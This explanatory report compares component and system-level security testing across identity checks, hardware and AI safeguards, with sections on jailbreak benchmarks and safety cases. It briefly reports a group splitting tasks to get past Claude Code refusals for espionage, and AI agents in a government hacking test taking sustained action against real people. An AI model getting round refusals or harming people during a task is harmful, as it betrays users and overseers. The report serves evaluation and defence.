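UK age checks are a more recent example. Since July 2025, online services that children are likely to use have been legally required to keep harmful content from them with effective age checks. A virtual private network (VPN) can make a user appear to be in another country, where the check may not apply. Daily users of VPN apps in the UK temporarily doubled to around 1.5 million after the rules took effect, according to a report by DSIT, the government's technology department. A test of how accurately software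 estimates ages from faces would not include this route, because the user never shows a face to the software.

The timing makes it very likely that the rules caused much of the increase, but many of the new users may have been adults who did not want to prove their age. Most people seem to have complied. *Report on the use of age assurance*, by the UK communications regulator Ofcom, records over 69 million completed checks on 32 services in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the previous six months. Its early finding is that circumvention "appears low". PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks* reports that 5% of children in an Ofcom survey said they had bypassed an age check. However, children may not admit to it, and 25% of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, though not necessarily to bypass a check.

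### Crimes that did not move

Criminologists have looked for displacement in many more settings and often do not find it. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, such as better locks or lighting. They also looked for the opposite effect, diffusion of benefits, in which a measure reduces crimes it did not target. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports their results.

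| What might change | Times examined | Displacement found | Diffusion of benefits found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, attribute diffusion partly to offenders' uncertainty. A burglar who hears about new cameras may not know which streets have them and may avoid the whole neighbourhood. Guerette and Bowers analysed 13 studies in more detail and found that when crime did move to nearby places, the increase there tended to be smaller than the reduction in the targeted area, so the measures were still worthwhile on average.

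Some of the cases involved money, so displacement would seem likely. New identity checks greatly reduced cheque fraud in Sweden, and researchers found no sign that the offenders had moved to any of a range of other crimes. When New York and Los Angeles tightened security at cash machines in the early 1990s, crime at the machines fell, and there was no evidence that bank robberies or other robberies increased. These results count against the claim that blocked attackers always find another way.

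The averages are a weaker guide to attacks on software. Only 49 of the 572 examinations looked at changes of method, the closest match to attackers who switch routes. Diffusion was as common as displacement overall because of the results for place. Without those, researchers found displacement in 28% of cases and diffusion in 17%. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing also advises treating the numbers as a general guide, because the reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" each effect, a fairly loose standard. Researchers can also miss displacement, for instance when offenders move to internet fraud or outside the study area.

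Motivation, familiarity and opportunity largely determine whether offenders move. A casual shoplifter may stop when the local shop adds security, while a career criminal who needs the income is more likely to learn another method. Fraudsters who attack banks for a living are more like the career criminal. Online communities that share tools make unfamiliar methods easier to learn, and attackers can often try an online service repeatedly to find out which defences it has. Displacement is therefore probably more common in attacks on software than in street crime, although the criminological studies do not test this directly.

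### Displacement or long-standing neglect?

Attackers who use an unmeasured route may have used it all along. In the two-route example, if route B had succeeded 60% of the time from the start, attackers would have earned 50 per attempt and ignored route A. Strengthening A would not have moved any attackers, but a later survey would still show every attack on route B, which the leaderboard did not test.

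British cash machines were closer to this case. For *Why Cryptosystems Fail*, Anderson (1993) interviewed former bank employees and criminals, examined victims' statements and searched the literature. Many of the failures he found were simple, such as bank staff stealing cards and PINs or thieves intercepting them in the post. When one bank dropped a rule that two employees must share control of new cards and PINs, its losses rose tenfold.

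Strong encryption does not seem to have driven thieves to these methods. Anderson lists many technical weaknesses in the banks' encryption systems, but only two of the cases led to losses, and thieves mostly did not need to exploit them. Criminals took fifteen years to discover a flaw in how one large British bank stored PINs on its cards. Organised crime in many countries ignored cash machines for years, and losses rose dramatically once it took an interest. A long period without attacks on a route may therefore mean only that nobody has tried it yet.

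Poor records allowed the neglect to continue. Many British banks told customers who complained that the banks' systems could not be at fault, and they kept no central records of complaints, so they could not follow patterns of fraud. Disputed withdrawals often took place near the customer's home. Banks treated this as evidence that the customer had been careless, but thefts by local branch staff would produce the same pattern. In the United States, banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. Anderson says this rule encouraged them to develop better security, which supports the point that developers have more reason to protect an unmeasured route when they pay for its failures.

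In his view, official certification made the problem worse. European governments certified security products on the assumption that buyers would install and run them almost without error. Many buyers lacked the skill to do this and built insecure systems from approved products. The certificates could therefore lead people to spend money on the wrong protection, even though no attacker had changed route.

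### The effect of a leaderboard and the effect of a defence

Chip cards, metal detectors and age checks are defences, so evidence about them does not show that a leaderboard displaces attackers. Attackers respond to what works, whether or not anyone publishes a score. A leaderboard adds to displacement if it leads developers to defend measured routes more, or unmeasured ones less, than they otherwise would. It could also move attackers directly by showing them which products are weakest.

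The biometrics company iProov said that injection attacks far outnumbered presentation attacks in October 2022. NIST did not begin accepting software for its liveness test until January 2023, so its ranking cannot have caused that imbalance. Earlier liveness tests and certificates may have contributed to it.

Records of attacks by route, before and after each change, would help to separate the explanations, because they predict different patterns.

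| Explanation | Measured route | Unmeasured route |
|---|---|---|
| A better defence displaced attackers | Attacks fall on products that improved | Attacks rise on the same products soon afterwards |
| A leaderboard added to displacement | Attacks fall more on ranked products than on similar unranked ones | Attacks rise more on ranked products |
| Developers had long neglected the route | Few attacks before or after | Many attacks before and after |
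| Tools became cheaper | No fall, or a similar fall on all products | Attacks rise on all products |
| More people signed up online | Attacks rise, but not per sign-up | Attacks rise, but not per sign-up |
| Detection improved | No change | Recorded attacks rise, but losses do not |

The records would need to include losses and the number of legitimate users as well as attacks. To isolate the leaderboard's effect, researchers would also need to know how much developers spent on defending each route before and after the ranking began. Simply comparing ranked and unranked products could still mislead, because developers who volunteer for a ranking may already have better defences or attract more attackers.

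A rule that forces companies to take a test by a fixed date, such as the French and EU requirements for injection tests, avoids part of that problem. Researchers could compare how fraud changed after the requirement at the identity providers it covers with how fraud changed at similar providers elsewhere. If attackers moved to forged documents or to providers outside the rules, that would be good evidence that the required test and the defences it prompted had displaced attacks, but it would not show the effect of a public ranking.

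Even well-documented attacks involving language models lack a record of what the attackers tried before, which is needed to tell whether they changed routes. The group that used Claude Code for espionage may have begun dividing its tasks only after its open requests were refused, or after learning from others whose requests had been refused, which would be displacement. It could also have planned to divide them from the start. Anthropic's account does not show which happened, and a count of successful attacks could not show it either.

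## How would a system-level evaluation work, and what are its limits?

An attacker needs only one working route, so a buyer wants to know how easily somebody could get past the whole product. Test results for the separate parts rarely show this, even when the tests are good.

### Three identity checks in separate tests

In its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), the US Department of Homeland Security tested products for the three checks that banks make when customers sign up online: document checks, face matching and liveness checks. Each check had its own track and its own entries. For each measure, such as the share of forgeries accepted, the department set a threshold for an effective product and a stricter goal.

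| Track | Products tested | Met every threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Face matching | 16 | 10 |
| Document checks | 7 | 1 |
| Active liveness checks (the user follows instructions) | 6 | 1 |
| Passive liveness checks | 12 | 1 |

Face matching went best. Five products also met all the stricter goals in tests with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. But Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median product's error rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner.

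The document checks did worst. The testers used identity documents from Maryland and California, and fraudulent ones from a laboratory that works with Department of Homeland Security investigators. Only two of the seven products accepted few enough forgeries to meet the threshold, and one of those two products still accepted just under 5.7% of them, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

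Liveness results varied widely. The best passive product missed 1.7% of spoofs. One active product missed none but rejected 6% of genuine users, over the 5% limit (Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*). Only one active product, from Idemia, met every threshold (Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*).

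### What happens when a bank combines the checks

Suppose a bank used the document check that accepted 5.7% of forgeries together with the liveness check that missed 1.7% of spoofs. If their errors were independent, the share of attackers who could beat both would be:

5.7% × 1.7% ≈ 0.1%

This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different vendors. Paravision supplied the liveness check. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* names Incode and Microblink as the companies claiming success with documents.

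The 0.1% applies only to attackers who have to beat both checks, such as a criminal who uses a forged document and wears a mask. A criminal willing to show their own face can put their portrait on a forged document. Their face is live and matches the portrait, so only the document check can stop them.

| Attacker's method | Document check | Liveness check | Share who get through |
|---|---|---|---|
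| Forged document and a false face | Accepts 5.7% | Misses 1.7% | About 0.1% |
| Forged document and the attacker's own face | Accepts 5.7% | Sees a live face | 5.7% |
| Stolen document and a mask of its owner | Sees a genuine document | Misses 1.7% | Up to 1.7% |

An attacker succeeds nearly 60 times as often with their own face as with a false one. The 1.7% in the last row is an upper limit because some masks would also fail the face-matching check.

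Even the 0.1% could be badly wrong, because the two checks' errors may not be independent. Suppose a tenth of attackers are skilled and get half of their forgeries and 15% of their false faces through, while everyone else nearly always fails. The checks could still have overall error rates of 5.7% and 1.7%, but about 0.75% of attackers would beat both. If everyone who beat the liveness check also beat the document check, the share would be 1.7%. To measure the actual share, testers would have to send the same attackers through both checks.

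Genuine customers have to pass every check, so false rejections add up. One document check in RIVR rejected 0.6% of genuine documents, and Idemia's liveness check rejected 4.8% of genuine users. A bank that used both would turn away about 5.4% of real customers if the errors were independent.

The bank's own rules also affect whether an attack succeeds. An attacker who could submit twelve different forgeries, each with a 5.7% chance of success, would have about an even chance of getting one accepted. A limit on attempts might therefore protect the bank as much as better software would, but a test of the document software cannot measure its effect.

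### A secure device with insecure software

In other products, each part works but the way they fit together creates a weakness. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) describes the IBM 4758, a device that banks used to protect encryption keys. It had the highest certificate available under FIPS-140, a US standard for such equipment. To open it, a thief would have had to get past layers of tamper-detecting mesh, hard resin, temperature sensors and X-ray detectors.

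The certificate did not cover the software that decided which keys could leave the device. That software let a 112-bit key leave only if another 112-bit key encrypted it. But it also supported older 56-bit keys, which an attacker could find by trying every possibility. The software did not check that the two halves of a 112-bit key belonged together, so an attacker could have the device create two 56-bit keys, work out both, and join them into a 112-bit key. The device would then release its other keys encrypted with this joined key, which the attacker knew.

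Finding two 56-bit keys separately takes at most 2⁵⁶ + 2⁵⁶ = 2⁵⁷ guesses, compared with 2¹¹² for a true 112-bit key. In 2001 the search took two days. The attacker never had to touch the mesh or the resin, so a stricter test of the casing would not have revealed the problem.

### The procedure, step by step

A system-level evaluation starts with the harm and works back to the product. For the bank, the steps could look like this:

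1. State the harm to prevent. "A criminal moves money through an account in a false name" is better than "the software accepts a false face", because it covers every way of reaching that end.
2. Set the attacker's resources, including money, time, skill and inside knowledge. A lone fraudster with $1,000 and a criminal group with a bribed employee need separate tests.
3. List the routes. These include the app, the web page, the telephone helpline and the procedure for recovering a lost account. Testers should be free to add routes that nobody listed.
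4. Test the deployed product from end to end, with the settings, suppliers and staff that real customers get.
5. Record what each success cost and how long it took, as well as whether the attack worked.
6. Include monitoring and response. If the fraud team freezes the account before any money moves, the attack has failed, even though it fooled the software.
7. Repeat the test when the product changes or when attackers get better tools.

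Most of these ideas are old. In 1970 a task force under Willis Ware advised the US Department of Defense on protecting classified information in shared computers. It proposed that inspectors certify a system's design, then certify each installation, including its operating procedures and the organisation running it, and repeat the certification periodically. Murdoch and colleagues point out that the main standards banks later relied on certify only the design.

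Time to success is hard to measure because many attempts fail. Suppose twenty testers each get ten working days to open a usable account in a false name. Three succeed, on days 2, 5 and 9, and the other seventeen run out of time. Together, the twenty testers work for 2 + 5 + 9 + (17 × 10) = 186 days, or an average of 62 days per success. If the chance of success is the same every day, the 95% confidence interval for that average runs from about 21 to 300 days.

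Even a rough figure like this can help with decisions. At $500 a day, 62 days of work costs $31,000. That would deter a criminal who expected to steal $5,000 once, but not one who could repeat the method on a hundred accounts. The bank would therefore also need to know how long the attack takes to repeat. Laboratories already rate this in their tests of biometric injection.

### How far does the system extend?

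Recent proposals for testing AI differ in how much they count as part of the system. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, include the most. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures somebody to a harmful web page or attachment. The email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. A model asked to write it isn't given the page behind the link, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

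Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, these include email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. Because they think any model can be misused, evaluators would instead try to find out early what attackers can do with AI that they couldn't do before.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and that developers have to judge case by case. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that models should refuse to produce images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They also say that testing and training models is useful, as long as it isn't the only defence. Their phishing argument is weaker for AI agents, because an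 agent that writes the email and builds the fake web page has access to both.

*Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, focuses more on the developer's own service. It recommends that a developer state what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether the evidence and plans are sufficient. It covers controls on who gets access and on what the model does, but not protection against theft of the model.

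These principles don't guarantee an end-to-end test. They allow evidence from attacks on all the safeguards combined, but also from attacks on individual components or from fixed datasets. A developer could therefore follow all five steps and still miss a weakness like the one in the IBM device. The institute does recommend that outsiders gather the evidence or at least assess it.

### From time spent to harm caused

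*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues at the institute and elsewhere, turns such evidence into an estimate of risk. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's example concerns a hypothetical developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. The novices have little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

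Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers the steps involved in causing the harm. Paid attackers then try to get the protected assistant to answer these requests, and the developer records how many each attacker has gotten answered after each hour of work. The result is a curve for each attacker instead of a single success rate.

Account bans are tested separately. If the attackers kept getting banned, they would spend less of their time looking for jailbreaks and the results would be erratic, so they keep their accounts and the developer adds a time penalty whenever it would have banned them. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and that time determines the penalty.

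The developer then calculates the expected harm with and without the assistant:

expected harm per year = attempts × average chance of success × harm per success

Safeguards reduce the chance of success by making each attempt take longer, so more people give up. Suppose ten people a year try to cause the harm, and each needs 100 answers from the assistant to have a 20% chance of success. Without safeguards, collecting the answers takes 20 days, and four of the ten people persist that long. The expected number of successes is then 4 × 20% = 0.8 a year. If getting round the safeguards takes another 40 days and only 5% of people persist for all 60, the expected number falls to 10 × 5% × 20% = 0.1 a year. If 0.05 successes a year would have happened without any assistant, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.05 a year.

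The calculation also helps the developer decide how fast it must respond to new attacks. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if somebody found a jailbreak that worked on every request. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit because novices needed time to use the answers, so the developer's target of fixing problems within one month was fast enough.

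Clymer and colleagues call their calculation "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", and most of its inputs come from expert judgement. The method suits harms that take weeks of work and many requests. If an attacker needs only a few answers, or can act within days, the developer may not be able to respond in time, a problem Clymer and colleagues leave open.

Testing the bans separately also means assuming, again, that the defenses are independent. The developer estimates an attack's total time by adding the time to jailbreak the model and the time to replace banned accounts. That estimate would be too high if attackers could avoid both obstacles at once, for example by using the same model through another company's service with weaker filters and no bans.

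### What have testers done so far?

NIST has gone furthest towards including the user. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing for finished applications under the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Testers send each application fixed prompts, then people attack it, and finally people use it for ordinary tasks. Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, 2025).

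The pilot used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. In one task, an application had to discuss a television series without revealing the plot. Spoilers stood in for private, proprietary or dangerous information, so anyone could try to extract them without risk. An application also broke the rules if it held back something it was allowed to say, so it could not succeed by refusing everything.

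NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier.

| Application's task | Fixed prompts | Under attack | Ordinary use | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Discussing television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Planning meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The overall score in each row equals the highest of the other three, so a good result at one level does not offset a bad one at another. The travel and television applications would have scored much better if the test had used only fixed prompts. The scores combine annotators' judgements with users' opinions on matters such as helpfulness, so they are not attack success rates.

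People also found the conversations hard to judge. In one set of 741 answers about whether an application had broken its rules, the annotators could not decide 111 times. It is also unclear how well the stand-in tasks predict behaviour with dangerous material, because a developer may have trained a model for months to refuse questions about weapons but never to protect the ending of a television series.

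NIST has since turned the pilot into guidance, publishing a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations in September 2026. A month earlier, NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) described a four-stage method that organisations can use to design tests of their own systems. The draft was open for comment until October 6.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested advanced models since November 2023. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers two years of that work and finds that safeguards are improving, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But tests of complete systems are still rare. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, finds that current evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards.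 They do not cover all the other layers, such as controls on who gets access and monitoring after release.

The GovAI report recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way a company offers a model. The same model may have strict filters in a public chatbot and weaker ones for approved customers or on a partner's platform. One score per model would hide that difference from a buyer, though attackers could find it by trying each service.

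### Cost and danger

Testing a whole system takes more work than testing its parts, especially when the failure rate is low. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need about 3,000 end-to-end attempts, all unsuccessful, to show that fewer than 0.1% of attackers get through. By the same rule, about 180 attempts could show that a liveness check misses fewer than 1.7% of spoofs, and about 50 could show that a document check accepts fewer than 5.7% of forgeries. Together, those 230 attempts support the 0.1% figure only if the two checks' errors are independent.

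The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* likewise says that evaluating all safeguards at once is often difficult, so the safety case tests some of them separately. A sensible compromise is to measure the parts with large tests, then run a smaller end-to-end test to look for attackers who get past several parts more often than the calculation predicts. System-level testers don't always need a precise rate. If one finds an easy attack that works every time, the bank already knows it has to fix something.

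Realistic tests can also harm people who are not part of them. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. It had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened the controls on internet access, began monitoring tests live, and reconsidered their design. By October it could resume most of its work. The test measured what the agents could do rather than how well a safeguard stopped them, but testers who used AI agents to attack a deployed product would risk the same harm.

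Testers cannot legally use some methods that a fraudster might, such as replacing a banned account with one opened under a stolen identity. Clymer and colleagues have experts estimate how much time such methods would save, so the result depends partly on expert opinion. Restricting what testers may do makes a test safer, but it also rules out some attack routes, much as the rules of a component test do.

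### Comparing products and finding faults

System-level results are hard to rank. NIST warns that comparing its three example scores is meaningless because each is for a different application and task. Results also depend on the attackers' skill, as in biometric injection tests.

Testers can reduce this problem by keeping the harm, the attackers and their budget the same for every product, while letting the attackers choose their methods. FAR.AI's leaderboard, described in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, tests every model under the same conditions, but its attacks do not adapt to the model's replies. A ranking that gave attackers more freedom would need several teams to test each product, so that differences between teams did not decide the order.

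An end-to-end result can also leave engineers unsure what to fix. One document check in RIVR rejected over 97% of genuine documents and accepted over 10% of forgeries, so it was more likely to accept a forgery than a real document. Someone testing a whole sign-up process would have seen only that hardly any customers got through. The cause could have been the document check, the face matching, the camera or confusing instructions.

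Recording what each part decides during an end-to-end test solves much of this problem, at least where one company controls all the parts. Engineers can then see, for example, that the liveness check accepted a mask and the matching software rejected it. They can also switch off one part at a time and repeat the attack. This is harder for a bank that buys its checks from outside suppliers, who may not share their records.

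### Who decides what the test covers?

Even a test of a "whole system" has a boundary, and whoever sets it may prefer not to find certain problems. Murdoch and colleagues describe how this happened with security certificates. Ware's task force wanted experts to test systems on behalf of the authority responsible for them, and the US National Security Agency originally did so. Under the later standards, the vendor chooses and pays a commercial laboratory, which gives the vendor a reason to pick one that works fast and asks few questions.

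Governments license the laboratories and issue the certificates themselves, to discourage lenient testing. Murdoch and colleagues knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence by 2012, and laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business.

They also describe a case in which nobody enforced the rules. The Ingenico i3300, a card terminal for shops, was advertised as having passed an evaluation under the international standard Common Criteria. The standard required such terminals to resist devices that record PINs. But a criminal could cut a small hole in the case, hook a paper clip onto a wire that carried unencrypted PINs and card details, and hide the recording device in a compartment at the back. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminal, but no government body had certified the result. Murdoch and colleagues could not find out which laboratory it was, and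 nobody would give them the report.

System-level testing makes this conflict of interest worse in one respect. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a developer that finds dangerous answers from its model can train the model to stop giving them. But if the developer builds a powerful way of attacking other people's systems, it may have no fix. It would then have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model that could do harm, so it would be better off not looking. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead such tests, though they warn that outsiders have interests too. They write that until 2024, much of the evidence on AI and biological weapons came from groups with the same few funders.

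A regulator could choose the laboratory, set the harm and the budget, and require the vendor to pay. Murdoch and colleagues suggest something close to this for payments, where customers and courts must rely on certificates they had no part in commissioning. They also propose that an advance in criminals' methods should trigger a new evaluation, even if the old certificate has not expired. Neither measure guarantees that evaluators will think of every route of attack, so testers with different backgrounds should be free to add their own.

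### Why keep component tests?

Component tests are still the best way to answer some questions. When a criminal shows their own face, for example, the whole attack succeeds as often as the document check fails. RIVR's document track measured that error rate directly, without needing a complete sign-up process.

Component tests are also quick to repeat. A developer that changes its software every week can run a fixed set of images or prompts after each update, while a full attack on the product might take a month. A sudden drop in a component's score could trigger a new end-to-end test before the next scheduled one.

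NIST is pursuing both approaches. It released its draft framework for testing systems in August 2026. The same month, it launched a programme that tests AI models on data their developers have never seen (Bordoloi, 2026, *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment*). Keeping the data secret prevents developers from training their models on it, but the operators of a live product can still watch the attacks arrive and adjust their defences.

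## What should a leaderboard say about what it did not test?

Buyers can allow for the gaps in a test only if they know about them, and about two thirds of safety benchmarks do not specify the risks they leave out. Maple and colleagues argue that a benchmark meant for procurement, release decisions or regulatory reporting must state why each attack and each kind of harm is included or excluded, and what remains uncovered. Gaikwad also calls for testers to declare what they exclude. A full scope statement would also cover languages and settings, since a filter that works on English posts may fail on Swahili ones.

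### What to write down

A scope statement can be short. MLCommons listed among the limitations of an earlier version of its jailbreak benchmark that it tested only single exchanges in English, and that its judge's error rates were not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions. It also helps to tell readers where to find information about what was left out. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) exclude attacks on computer infrastructure, but explain that ordinary security controls deal with these attacks and name the publication that lists the controls.

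Narrowing a claim takes much less work than widening a test. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 language-model benchmarks and found that 16 had done nothing about the risk of defining a task more broadly than the benchmark can cover. Because no benchmark can cover everything that people do with a general-purpose model, they want designers to state which part their benchmark covers rigorously.

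Current documentation often falls short of this. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) cites research showing that the documents developers publish with their models are weak on limitations and evaluation procedures. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard way to report how evaluators carried out a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers public information about 635 benchmarks and shows what is missing. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information the tool looks for. That figure may be too low, because the tool had detailed descriptions of only 211 benchmarks, and the designers of the others may have published information that it did not collect.

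The tool fills in most of its records automatically because evaluators have seldom adopted forms that they had to complete by hand. But it cannot fill in what a benchmark excludes if nobody wrote that down. With a shared grid of known attacks, anyone can place a benchmark on the grid and see which of those attacks it does not test, including ones its designers never considered. The grid still omits attacks that nobody has thought of. Iyer and colleagues released their grid so that others could add new benchmarks and track whether the gaps were closing.

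### A model statement

Suppose that an invented benchmark, PostCheck 1.0, ranks filters for hate speech. Its scope statement could read:

- PostCheck 1.0 measures how often a filter misses hateful posts and how often it flags harmless ones, using 5,000 text posts in English and Polish.
- The posts include misspelled slurs, coded phrases in use by June 2026, and harmless posts that quote insults.
- The testers left out other languages and newer phrases because they lacked reviewers, and plan to add them.
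- The test cannot cover images, conversations or networks of accounts, because it scores one text at a time.
- The testers left out some terrorist material because the law forbids them to hold it.
- Use the scores to compare text filters in these two languages, not to estimate how much hate speech a platform misses.

The third and fourth lines are separate because a buyer who needs Spanish can ask the testers to add it to the next version, while one who needs to know about images has to find another test.

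### Why testers keep attacks secret

A complete scope statement would name every attack in the test. Developers could then train against those attacks, and criminals could use them. If the judge were also published, a developer could build it into the product, block every reply it would mark as unsafe, and get a perfect score.

McGregor and colleagues estimated how well benchmarks guard against such problems. Their method, BenchRisk, lists the ways in which a benchmark could mislead its users and gives each one a severity between 0 and 1. The likelihood starts at 1 and falls if the designers take precautions:

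risk = severity × likelihood

For example, developers with unlimited access to a benchmark can keep adjusting a model until its score improves. This failure has a severity of 0.8. Limiting access to the test cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24 and the benchmark gets 0.56 points. The total for each group of failures is rescaled so that 100 means the designers have dealt with every known risk.

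One group concerns longevity, or how long a benchmark stays useful. AILuminate, the general safety benchmark on which MLCommons bases its jailbreak test, scored 75. ARC-AGI-Private, a secret set of puzzles for AI competitions, scored 52. None of the other 24 benchmarks scored above 28, and six scored zero. McGregor and colleagues attribute the low scores mostly to the designers' aims. Academics are encouraged to publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

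These scores reflect expert opinion about precautions, not observations of how long the benchmarks lasted. McGregor and colleagues compared scores on seven benchmarks over time and found that models improved more slowly on ARC-AGI-Private than on the others, but they consider the sample far too small to support a conclusion. AILuminate's high score deserves some caution because it shares an author with the project that scored it, although BBQ, which also shares an author with that project, scored zero for longevity.

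### What MLCommons publishes and what it keeps

Because outsiders cannot check hidden attacks, MLCommons publishes its methods and summary results and lets authorised reviewers see the rest.

| | Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | The categories and how they work | The attacks chosen from each category, the prompts and the code |
| Judge | Its steps, scoring rules and error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and its thresholds |
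| Results for each model | Overall grade and resilience gap | Results by kind of harm and by category of attack |
| Results for all models together | By kind of harm and by category of attack | Individual replies and human labels |

The published classification divides its eight categories of attack into 17 mechanisms. Maple and colleagues assign each attack to one mechanism and report results for eleven attacks, so at least six mechanisms have no results, and the public cannot tell which ones. MLCommons could name the tested mechanisms without releasing any prompts, although developers might then concentrate on those mechanisms.

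The secrecy is also incomplete. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, AILuminate has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 confidential ones for the official test. The 264 harmful requests in the jailbreak benchmark come from the public set, so a developer could train a model to refuse the original requests, but could not train it on the exact attack prompts. Maple and colleagues plan to use the confidential set in future.

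Authorised review can make up for some of what the public cannot see. So far it has included a check of the attack code by one of MLCommons' own member organisations, but a reviewer with no ties to MLCommons would give buyers more assurance.

The first of MLCommons's two reasons for withholding each model's results by kind of harm is that publishing them could be dangerous. Nobody can take back a published result, so Maple and colleagues considered the worst realistic harm from each release. A table showing which models most often help with weapons could guide criminals to those models, and developers cannot centrally fix an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. For weapons, Maple and colleagues expect never to publish anything more detailed than combined results for all models.

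The other reason is accuracy. MLCommons has decided to release results as sensitive as those on child sexual exploitation only with margins of error, which it cannot yet calculate properly. Its judge makes too many mistakes and gives only a yes or no, so a margin of error would account for the choice of requests but not for uncertainty in the judge's verdicts. Child-safety experts advised that each model's results would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse, and MLCommons expects to publish them in later versions.

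The samples are also small. By the 3/*n* rule, a model that gave no unsafe replies to the 24 plain requests about one kind of harm could still have a true unsafe-reply rate of about 12% on such requests. This is a good reason to withhold the figures, but without them a company running a service for teenagers cannot look up how a particular model handles self-harm.

### Reading a score

Suppose an online shop wants to build a customer assistant on a model that MLCommons graded "Very Good". The assistant will read messages and photographs, look up suppliers' web pages and issue refunds. The shop should first find the benchmark's scope clause, which limits the test to single text messages from an attacker with no other access. It should then list the ways an attacker could reach the assistant, mark those the benchmark tested, and ask for separate evidence on the rest.

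| Route into the assistant | Tested? | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A single message asking for harmful content | Yes | Confirmation that the grade applies to the same version of the model |
| A conversation that leads up to the request | No | A test in which the attacker responds to each reply |
| A request hidden in a photograph | No | A test with images |
| Instructions planted on a supplier's page | No | A prompt injection test using the shop's own tools |
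| A false story told to get a refund | No | Attempts to obtain refunds from a copy of the finished product |
| Messages that run up the shop's bill | No | Spending limits, and a test that records costs |

Five empty rows out of six do not mean that five sixths of attacks would succeed. The shop should start with the routes that would be easy to attack and could lose it a lot of money, probably refunds. An auditor could also ask MLCommons for access to the detailed results.

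A regulator can make such a list compulsory. The latest edition of NIST's identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, adds controls for injection attacks and forged media. A company that checks identities remotely must meet a separate requirement for each of several attack routes.

| Route | What NIST requires |
|---|---|
| A false face shown to the camera | Fewer than 7% of attacks succeed in a test that follows ISO/IEC 30107-3 |
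| False images fed into the data stream | Technical checks that a genuine camera produced the images, with no pass mark |
| Forged or altered images and video | Analysis by software that the company has tested on available forgeries, with no pass mark |
| A forged document | Automated checks accept no more than 10% of forgeries and reject no more than 10% of genuine documents |
| An impostor whose face matches the document | No more than one false match in 10,000 comparisons |

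A good result in one row cannot make up for a bad one in another. The evidence is stronger for some routes than for others, because NIST requires independent tests of face matching and biometric attack detection but only recommends them for document checks. The limit for document checks is also loose, since a company could accept one forgery in ten and still meet it.

Companies must publish their biometric and document test results. For forged media, they must record which kinds of forgery they tested and how many their software missed, but they have to share this only when asked by a relying party, which is a bank, agency or other organisation that depends on the identity check. A bank that never asks may not find out which kinds of forgery the company did not test.

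### Could a list of gaps guide attackers?

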